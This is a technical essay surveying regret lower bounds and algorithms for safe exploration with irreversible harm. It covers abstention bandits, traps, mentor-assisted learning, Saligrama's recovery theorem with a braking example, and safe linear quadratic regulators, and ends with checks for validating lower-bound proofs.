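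The learner then abstains or commits. Abstaining earns 0 and gives no information about what the policy would have done. Committing means running the policy for that round, which earns $r(x_t)$ plus noise. This reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The learner can abstain again in the next round, so "commit" here does not mean losing every safe continuation. Harm counts as negative reward, and there is no separate safety requirement. Regret compares the learner with someone who knows $r$ and picks the better option in every round.

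Liaw and Plaut assume the policy is useful in the most familiar situation, so $r(0) > 0$. They also assume $r$ is $L$-Lipschitz, which means the rewards for two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

### The cost of a blind first trial

Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut's first theorem concerns inputs whose average distance from the origin is infinite. For such inputs, there is a reward function for which every algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

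The proof uses $r(x) = 1 - L\|x\|$. Committing in round one loses at least $L\|x_1\| - 1$ compared with abstaining, and regret in later rounds is never negative. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;\ge\; L\,\mathbb{E}\|x_1\| - 1 = \infty .$$

For example, let $L = 1$ and let the distance exceed any $\rho \ge 1$ with probability $1/\rho$. The first trial loses less than 1 unit in half of all runs, but the average loss is infinite. Losses ten times as large are a tenth as likely, so each further factor of ten adds the same amount to the average.

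Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first does not help, nor does committing with a fixed positive probability instead of always. The problem arises only when the input's average distance from the origin is infinite. Since $r(0) > 0$, a commit never loses more than $L\|x\|$, so a finite average distance would make the expected loss finite. The learner can also avoid the problem by committing only when the input is close enough to the origin.

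### No evidence before the first commit

The second theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when every input in a run of $T$ rounds is at distance $T$ from the origin.

The two environments are

$$r^+(x) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r^-(x) = 1 - L\|x\| .$$

The reward functions $r^+$ and $r^-$ both meet the assumptions and give a reward of 1 at the origin. At distance $T$, a commit earns 1 under $r^+$ and loses $LT-1$ under $r^-$. We take $T > 1/L$ so that the loss is positive.

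Until the learner first commits, its inputs have the same distribution in both environments, and abstaining earns 0 in both. Its record up to the decision to commit therefore has the same distribution in both, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is zero. By Le Cam's two-point bound, no test based on this record can distinguish the environments better than guessing.

Let $q$ be the probability that the learner ever commits. The stopped record determines this event, so $q$ is the same in both environments. Under $r^-$, a learner that commits loses at least $LT-1$. Under $r^+$, a learner that never commits loses 1 unit per round. This gives

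$$R_T(r^-) \ge q\,(LT-1), \qquad R_T(r^+) \ge (1-q)\,T .$$

The larger of the two regrets is at least half their sum:

$$\max\{R_T(r^-),\,R_T(r^+)\} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big[\,q\,(LT-1) + (1-q)\,T\,\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\min\{LT-1,\;T\}.$$

The last step holds because the bracket is a weighted average of $LT-1$ and $T$, which is at least the smaller of the two. The bound grows linearly in $T$, which proves the theorem. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 499.5 units.

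In the last step of their proof, Liaw and Plaut instead multiply the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$ by the smaller of the two losses. This does not establish linear regret, because the product is zero for a learner that never commits, even though that learner loses $T$ units under $r^+$. The theorem is correct, and using the weighted average repairs the proof.

A single commit would reveal which environment the learner is in. With $L = 1$, 1,000 rounds and normal noise of standard deviation 1, the mean readings in the two environments differ by 1,000 standard deviations, a KL divergence of 500,000 nats. But under $r^-$, the learner must lose 999 units to get this evidence.

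If a bad commit loses $M$ units, worst-case regret is at least $MT/(M+T)$ even with the best choice of $q$. With $M = 10T$, this bound is about 91% of $T$. As $M$ grows, the bound approaches $T$, which is everything the learner could have earned by committing.

### What caution can achieve

For inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm with sublinear regret. It abstains when the input is clearly further than $\ln T$ from the origin. It divides the region within that distance into cubes of side $T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and commits in each cube until the data show, with high confidence, that committing there loses reward.

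The algorithm allows some harm. Over 10,000 rounds the limit is 9.2, so with $L = 1$ a commit may lose a little over 9 units. Anyone who counts such losses as safety violations cannot use the algorithm.

Its expected regret is at most of order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} \;+\; T\;\mathbb{P}\big(\|x\| \ge \ln T\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The second term is the reward it may give up by abstaining on distant inputs. In the earlier example, where a blind first trial had infinite expected cost, this term is about 7% of $T$ over a million rounds. When every input is at distance $T$, it equals $T$, in agreement with the second theorem.

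The first term grows quickly with the dimension $n$. Ignoring logarithms, halving the average regret per round takes 8 times as many rounds in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten. A learner that always abstains has a regret of at most $T$. With the logarithms included, $L+\sigma^2 = 1$ and no hidden constant, the first term falls below $T$ only after about 24 million rounds in one dimension and $10^{20}$ in two. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but it has to know $L$ and the noise level in advance.

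### Traps

As Liaw and Plaut point out, mistakes in their model are irreparable only relative to a given horizon. A loss of 1,000 units ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but hardly matters in a run of a million. In a Markov decision process, a mistake can be worse because it can move the learner to a state where it loses reward in every remaining round. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a *trap* if reaching it forces regret to grow linearly.

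In Kosoy's version of Heaven or Hell, one action gives a reward of 1 per round and the other leads to a state with no reward forever. The two environments swap these actions, so every algorithm has regret of about $T/2$ or more in one of them.

Most regret guarantees for reinforcement learning rule out traps by assumption. In episodic learning, the environment returns to its starting state at regular intervals, so a mistake can ruin at most one episode. Other guarantees assume that the learner can reach every state from every other state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call this *ergodicity* and object that most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them reasonably well. For example, a model helicopter that has crashed can't return to its starting state. Under such an assumption, an algorithm can favour whatever it has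 tried least, but this rule is unsafe near a trap.

A less obvious way to handle traps is to compare the learner with the best policy from its present position. A learner caught in a trap then has no further regret, since no policy could do better from there. Even this weak standard is dangerous to meet. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that eventually perform as well as possible from where they are, in every computable environment. They prove that if the true environment offers no way to earn almost the maximum reward forever, such an agent will, with probability one, end up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning unable to bring about its own destruction.

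The proof starts with an agent that tries some course of action only finitely often. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but one more try there would bring the maximum reward forever. To do well in that environment too, the agent must keep trying every course of action. If each try carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 99.3% chance of being destroyed within 500 tries.

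Moldovan and Abbeel instead require that the learner can return to its starting state with a chosen probability whenever someone recalls it. One return plan must work across the environments the learner considers possible. Suppose there are two equally likely environments. From some state, the way back is up in one and down in the other, and a wrong turn cannot be undone. Each environment has a safe return, but a learner that doesn't know which one it is in has only an even chance of getting back.

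### Asking a mentor

A mentor can provide evidence about a risky action before the learner takes it. In the two-door problem, the mentor knows which door to take and points left in one environment and right in the other. The learner can identify the environment from a single answer, so the divergence is infinite and the lower bound disappears.

An unreliable mentor provides less information. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, it carries 1.76 nats. By the lemma of Kaufmann and colleagues, a learner that may pick the wrong door once in a million runs needs at least about eight answers on average. If the mentor always repeats the same mistake, further questions provide no more information.

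Kosoy's learner can let an advisor make any decision in its place. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some small probability of taking an optimal action in every state. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis not yet ruled out, and otherwise it delegates. Any action the advisor might take is safe because the advisor avoids traps.

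With a discount factor $\gamma$, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. Kosoy proves that total regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of the horizon, and the number of delegations at most as the 1/4 power. Ignoring constants, the bounds for a horizon of 10,000 rounds are 1,000 units of regret and 10 delegations. The constants grow with the number of hypotheses. The learner can end up better than its advisor because regret is measured against the optimal policy.

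Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible environments. Their agent considers just enough of the most probable ones to cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, and plans for the worst of these. It tends to ask a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better than this cautious plan. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on the number of questions.

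The agent also avoids causing things that have never happened before. For almost any such event, its list contains a copy of the true environment in which the event ends all reward. Until the event happens, the copy and the truth predict the same observations, so no amount of data can count against the copy. With $\beta$ close enough to 1, the agent keeps the copy in mind and leaves the event alone. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

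$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true environment and $c$ is the prior probability of the copy relative to it. With $w = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, a limit of one in a million requires $1-\beta = 10^{-9}$. The agent stays just as wary of harmless new events, unless the mentor causes one first. It is also an idealisation, since nobody can compute its beliefs in general.

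### How many questions are enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can ask a perfectly safe mentor for help. They prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the time horizon $T$, the probability of catastrophe tends to one in the worst case.

In the construction, the inputs are random points on a line divided into many short sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one, and an answer about one section doesn't help the learner in the others. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, the learner can ask 1,000 questions, and the risky action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 uses on average. In at least 9,000 sections the learner never asks, so it guesses and is wrong about half the time. It makes about 450,000 risky choices, and the probability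 that none of them causes a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The learner needs to ask fewer questions if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a standard learning algorithm could pick up. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues used this to handle traps in environments with infinitely many states. Their learner predicts what the mentor would do and follows the prediction if the mentor has taken that action in a similar state, and otherwise it asks. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions. They assume that an action the mentor takes in one state is almost as good in similar states.

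Over a million rounds with states described by one number, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner asks about 32,000 questions. It makes about 32 wrong predictions in familiar states, each adding at most 0.001 to the probability of leaving the mentor's path. The total is about 3%, and leaving the path costs at most a million units, so the regret is about 32,000. In $n$ dimensions, both the number of questions and the regret grow as

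$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} .$$

With ten dimensions, the learner asks in more than half of the million rounds.

### When the mentor is missing or wrong

Liaw and Plaut's model does not include a mentor because one may not be available. Providing a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical, and even when help is on its way, the system has to behave safely until it arrives.

A mentor's mistakes weaken the guarantees in different ways. Kosoy's proof requires an advisor who never enters a trap. Both papers by Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so their learner can match a dangerous mentor and still have no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

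It can be safer to let a mentor act in the learner's place than to rely on the mentor to veto dangerous actions. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor supervising the learner may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster. The same mentor might never carry out such a sequence, because it is so complicated.

The learner also has to know when to ask the mentor. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues measures exactly how far the current state is from earlier ones, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem. Asking also doesn't help the learner choose if the mentor has never been through either door, because the mentor then gives the same answer whichever door leads to heaven, and the divergence is zero again.

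## Judging whether the obstruction is real

A claimed lower bound is false if some algorithm meets the same safety requirement in the same environments and has less regret than the bound allows. A reader can test the bound by looking for such an algorithm. The best candidates repeat an experiment that is safe, yields information and leaves the system as it was. Saligrama's recovery theorem gives conditions under which a learner with such an experiment approaches the safe oracle.

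### The recovery theorem

The unknown is a single number $\theta$ between known limits $\underline\theta$ and $\overline\theta$, where smaller values call for more caution. Time is divided into episodes. In episode $t$ the learner picks a design value $\vartheta_t$, behaves as if $\theta$ were equal to it, and gets a reading

$$y_t = \theta a_t + \xi_t ,$$

where $a_t$ is a known signal strength and the noise $\xi_t$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The accumulated information is $V_t = \sum_{s\le t} a_s^2/\sigma^2$. The theorem requires that:

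- $\theta$ stays the same throughout the run.
- Whenever $\vartheta_t \le \theta$, the experiment is safe, and afterwards the system returns to a common state from which the next experiment can start.
- Designing for $\vartheta_t$ instead of $\theta$ costs at most $\omega(\theta - \vartheta_t)$ in expected reward, where $\omega$ is a non-decreasing function with $\omega(0) = 0$.
- The reward in an episode lies between 0 and some $r_{\max}$.
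- The first experiment already yields some information.

The device that may be worn fails the second condition, because each probe uses headroom that never comes back.

The policy starts at $\underline\theta$. From then on it computes the least-squares estimate $\hat\theta_t$ and designs for the lower end of a confidence interval, $\vartheta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t - b_t$, or for the nearest value within the known limits. The radius is

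$$b_t = \frac{1}{V_t}\sqrt{2(V_t+\nu)\,\log\frac{\sqrt{1+V_t/\nu}}{\delta}} ,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of a violation and $\nu > 0$ is a tuning constant.

To prove that the policy is safe, we write the estimation error as $M_t/V_t$ with $M_t = \sum_{s\le t} a_s\xi_s/\sigma^2$. For any fixed $\lambda$, the quantity $\exp(\lambda M_t - \lambda^2V_t/2)$ is a non-negative martingale that starts at 1. Averaging it over a normal distribution for $\lambda$ with mean 0 and variance $1/\nu$ gives another such martingale, whose logarithm is

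$$\frac{M_t^2}{2(V_t+\nu)} - \frac12\log\Big(1+\frac{V_t}{\nu}\Big).$$

The probability that this logarithm ever reaches $\log(1/\delta)$ is at most $\delta$, by Ville's inequality. Solving for $M_t$ gives the radius $b_t$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every interval in the run contains $\theta$. In such a run the design value never exceeds $\theta$, and every episode is safe.

The same intervals limit the loss. The design value is at most $2b_{t-1}$ below $\theta$, so episode $t$ loses at most $\omega(2b_{t-1})$. In the remaining runs, which have probability at most $\delta$, an episode loses at most $r_{\max}$. Adding this up gives

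$$R_T \;\le\; r_{\max} + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\omega(2b_{t-1})\big] + r_{\max}(T-1)\,\delta .$$

With $\delta = T^{-2}$, the last term is negligible. If every experiment yields at least a fixed amount of information and $\omega$ is linear, the $t$-th term of the sum is of order $\sqrt{(\log T)/t}$. The sum of $1/\sqrt t$ from $t=1$ to $T$ is about $2\sqrt T$, so regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

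Regret grows at different rates in other systems. If the loss grows with the square of the error, regret is of order $\log^2 T$. If the information grows only as $\sqrt t$ and $\omega$ is linear, regret is of order $T^{3/4}\sqrt{\log T}$, which is still sublinear.

### Braking in front of a wall

In the braking example, a vehicle starts each episode at distance $D$ from a wall and picks an entry speed $v$, which is also its reward. It then brakes as hard as it can and stops after distance $v^2/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is its unknown braking efficiency. The oracle enters at $\sqrt{2D\theta}$ and stops exactly at the wall. A controller that assumes a braking efficiency $\vartheta \le \theta$ enters at $\sqrt{2D\vartheta}$ and stops after distance $D\vartheta/\theta$, at or before the wall.

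Every stop gives a noisy measurement of $\theta$, so maximal braking is safe and informative. The vehicle then returns to its starting point. It gives up at most $\sqrt{D/(2\underline\theta)}\,(\theta-\vartheta)$ in speed, so $\omega$ is linear and all the conditions hold.

Saligrama simulates 5,000 episodes with $D = 1$, $\theta = 1$, $\sigma = 0.3$ and limits of 0.5 and 1.5. The permitted probability of ever hitting the wall is $5{,}000^{-2}$, or one in 25 million. The table shows how the controller speeds up when its estimate happens to be exactly right. The oracle's speed is 1.41.

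| Measurements so far | Radius $b_t$ | Design value | Entry speed | Loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.414 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.27 | 0.139 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.94 | 1.37 | 0.044 |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 0.97 | 1.39 | 0.020 |

For about the first 15 episodes, the radius is so large that the controller stays at the lowest speed. Over the whole run it loses about 190 units, compared with 2,071 for a controller that always enters at the lowest speed.

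The binary lower bound is consistent with these numbers. We take an efficiency of 1 as the target and 0.986 as the alternative, and define commitment as entering too fast for the alternative. The 5,000 measurements provide at most 5.4 nats, while the permitted risk of one in 25 million requires about 17. A safe controller therefore fails to commit in at least 64% of runs. A run without commitment loses at least 50 units, so the expected loss is at least 32. The best achievable regret at this efficiency is between 32 and 190 units. If the alternative moves closer to the target as the run gets longer, the lower bound also grows as $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so the safety requirement slows this learner but does not stop it from learning.

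### An accurate estimate can still be unsafe

Under *certainty equivalence*, the controller uses the average of its measurements, $\hat\theta$, as if it were the true value $\theta$, and enters at $\sqrt{2D\hat\theta}$. It hits the wall exactly when $\hat\theta$ is above $\theta$, so the probability of a crash stays at one half however many measurements it has.

More measurements reduce only the size of the overshoot. With the numbers above, when a controller overshoots, it does so by an average of 7.6% of the distance with 10 measurements and 0.76% with 1,000.

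Saligrama also calculates the probability of at least one collision. The controller stays safe through episode $n+1$ only if none of the first $n$ running totals of the noise is positive. For any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric around zero, the probability of this is

$$\binom{2n}{n}\Big/\,4^n .$$

For $n = 10$, the probability that the controller has avoided the wall is 0.176, so the probability that it has hit the wall by the eleventh episode is about 82%. This rises to 94% by episode 101 and tends to one. If the errors were independent, the probability would be 99.9% by the eleventh episode. They are not independent because successive averages share most of their data, so a controller that has been too cautious tends to stay that way for a while.

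The estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value, but safety at the wall depends on the sign of the error, not just its size. The oracle leaves no margin, so even a tiny overestimate causes a collision.

A margin below the estimate solves the problem. Limiting the violation probability to one in 25 million in a single episode requires a margin of 5.4 standard errors. The confidence radius, which protects all 5,000 episodes together, is 6.5 standard errors at the end of the run. The stronger guarantee therefore needs only a slightly larger margin, and the controller's trouble came from its decision rule rather than from a lack of evidence.

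### Regulators that keep learning

The braking example has one unknown number and a convenient reset. Research on the linear quadratic regulator, the control problem behind the earlier regulator examples, shows that safe operation can stay informative in a single uninterrupted run. The state follows

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$$

with unknown $A$ and $B$ and random disturbances $w_t$. Without constraints, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Three results add constraints that apply at every step.

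Li, Das, Shamma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, prove regret of order $T^{2/3}$. They assume the disturbances are bounded but have at least a fixed chance of pushing the state noticeably in any direction, so the learner keeps getting information about how the system responds. They also assume the constraints leave some slack and the learner starts with a small set of candidate models.

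Schiffer and Janson's *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* gets its $\sqrt T$ rate partly from the constraint. Their learner starts from a known safe controller with a little margin and adds random inputs for about $\sqrt T$ rounds. After that, if the noise seldom brings the state near its limits, the learner can almost ignore them. Otherwise the constraint speeds up learning. An ordinary linear controller sets $u = -Kx$, so the average next state is $(a-bK)x$, and the data determine only $a - bK$. Near a limit, the learner has to depart from this rule, and those rounds supply a different combination of $a$ and $b$. The two combinations together determine $a$ and $b$, and the error falls as $1/\sqrt t$.

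*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) extends the $\sqrt T$ rate to multidimensional states and commands. The analysis assumes a known controller that satisfies the constraints with a margin, and Gaussian disturbances that affect every direction of the state. The algorithm uses this margin for random inputs during about the first $\sqrt T$ rounds. It then computes an optimistic controller and mixes it with the safe one until the result verifiably meets the constraints.

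| Result | Regret, up to logarithms | At 10,000 rounds, without constants | What keeps safe operation informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | $T^{2/3}$ | 464 | Disturbances in every direction |
| Schiffer and Janson (one dimension) | $\sqrt T$ | 100 | Random inputs within a known margin, then the constraint |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | $\sqrt T$ | 100 | Disturbances in every direction and random inputs within a known margin |

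In all three, the unknown quantities govern how the state moves, so a disturbed state provides information about them. By contrast, the regulator with an unknown constraint direction has linear regret because its state moves in the same way whichever channel uses the margin. Even a lot of excitation doesn't help unless it provides information about which actions are safe.

We also have to compare the definitions of safety before using such a result to refute a lower bound. Hutchinson and colleagues limit the probability of violating each constraint in each round. With a limit of 1%, a controller may violate a constraint about 100 times in 10,000 rounds, which uniform chance safety would not permit. Making the limit stricter for longer runs does not make the results comparable, because the constant in their regret bound may grow as a power of the inverse of the limit.

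Li and colleagues measure regret against the best safe linear controller, which may be much worse than the best safe policy of any kind. Schiffer and Janson use a stronger benchmark, the best controller that is linear except where that would violate a safety limit. An algorithm can match either benchmark and still perform much worse than the safe oracle.

Algorithms for reinforcement learning rely on similar conditions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total regret of a robot that has a conservative fallback policy and starts afresh in each episode. At every step, the robot adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further harm from taking the next action and then switching to the fallback. If the total would reach its harm budget, it switches immediately. The method requires a model with well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. The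 budget also limits only expected harm, which is again a weaker requirement than avoiding violations throughout a run.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider a rover on Mars that knows how it moves but not which terrain is safe. It starts in a known safe area and enters a location only if it can certify that the location is safe and that it can get back. It also needs to know how quickly safety can change between locations. Suppose locations are one metre apart, a safety score can change by up to 0.1 per metre, and a long corridor exceeds the required score by only 0.05 throughout. The corridor is safe, but the rover can never certify its way through. If the best samples lie beyond the corridor, even the best policy within the certified area falls short of the safe oracle.

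### Five questions to ask of a proof

A search for a better algorithm may fail even when the bound is wrong, so the proof needs checking too. The most common errors are in the definition of commitment and the quantities that depend on it.

1. **Is the commitment rule predictable?** The learner's history and its chosen action must settle whether it has committed. Suppose a proof defines commitment on the device as a full-command round whose reading is below 0.5, but leaves that reading out of the evidence. For a controller that runs one such round, the proof counts zero nats and concludes that commitment is equally likely on both devices. The true probabilities are 69% on a healthy device and 31% on a worn one. A rule based on the hidden state fails differently. If commitment means that the device overheats, it never happens on a healthy device, and the inequality does not restrict the learner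 at all.

2. **Is the divergence stopped in time?** Counting evidence that arrives after commitment makes the bound weak or empty, as the full-run inequality for the device showed. Leaving out evidence that arrives earlier is worse, because the bound can then be false. With a sensor that reads the remaining headroom, a proof that counts only the rounds with a positive command would miss all the readings taken while idle. It might then claim a loss of at least 864 units over 1,000 rounds, when a safe controller exists that loses about 30.

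3. **Does commitment imply harm under the alternative?** If it does not, the commitment allowance may be far larger than the permitted risk. Suppose a proof compares braking efficiencies of 1 and 0.9 over 100 episodes, but treats any entry speed above 1.00 as commitment. Setting the allowance to one in 10,000 then gives a loss of at least 13 units. But a vehicle with either efficiency can safely enter at 1.34 every time, and at an efficiency of 1 this loses only 7. The true allowance is 1, and the bound disappears.

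4. **Is the oracle held to the same safety rule?** To find out, we can let the learner know the true environment. Its best possible regret should then be zero. If the oracle may overheat a worn device, it earns 1,000 units, and a safe controller that knows the device is worn still has a regret of 955. None of that loss comes from having to learn.

5. **Is the gap large on the scale claimed?** When the wear is known to be between 0.5 and 1, the oracle gap over 10,000 rounds is only 59 units, so the loss cannot support a claim of linear regret. The correction for unsafe runs also matters. With a permitted risk of 1%, the general formula subtracts up to 100 units, more than the whole gap. A reader should also check whether the system itself changes with the horizon, for example through a safety margin that shrinks as $T$ grows. The proof then concerns a sequence of different systems, and its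 rate need not apply to any one of them.

### Growing evidence does not prove recovery

If a proof passes these checks, a bound on the information available before the learner commits is enough to establish an obstruction. A learner whose evidence grows without limit may still be unable to approach the oracle, so unbounded information doesn't rule out an obstruction.

Evidence can fall short even when it grows at the same rate as the requirement. Suppose the available evidence is $\tfrac12\log T$ nats and the permitted risk is $T^{-2}$, which requires about four times as much evidence. The learner then commits in at most about a quarter of long runs and loses at least three quarters of the gap. Saligrama leaves open the general case where evidence grows without bound but more slowly than $T$. The recovery theorem covers some of these cases, but only when there is a single unknown number and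 the experiment can be repeated.

Evidence can also arrive too late to use, like the pilot's fuel readings. Suppose a vehicle can test its brakes in a depot any number of times, gaining half a nat per test, but the only road out closes after ten tests. Taking the road gives a high reward if the brakes are good and causes an accident if they are worn. A vehicle that stays in the depot never commits, so the precommitment information grows in proportion to $T$, even though no vehicle can leave with more than 5 nats.

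The obstruction is real here, but the binary theorem gives no useful bound for long runs. We can fix the proof by ending the record when the road closes, because by then the vehicle has either left or lost its chance to leave. With an allowance of one in a million, the 5 nats then imply that a vehicle with good brakes never leaves in at least 59% of runs.
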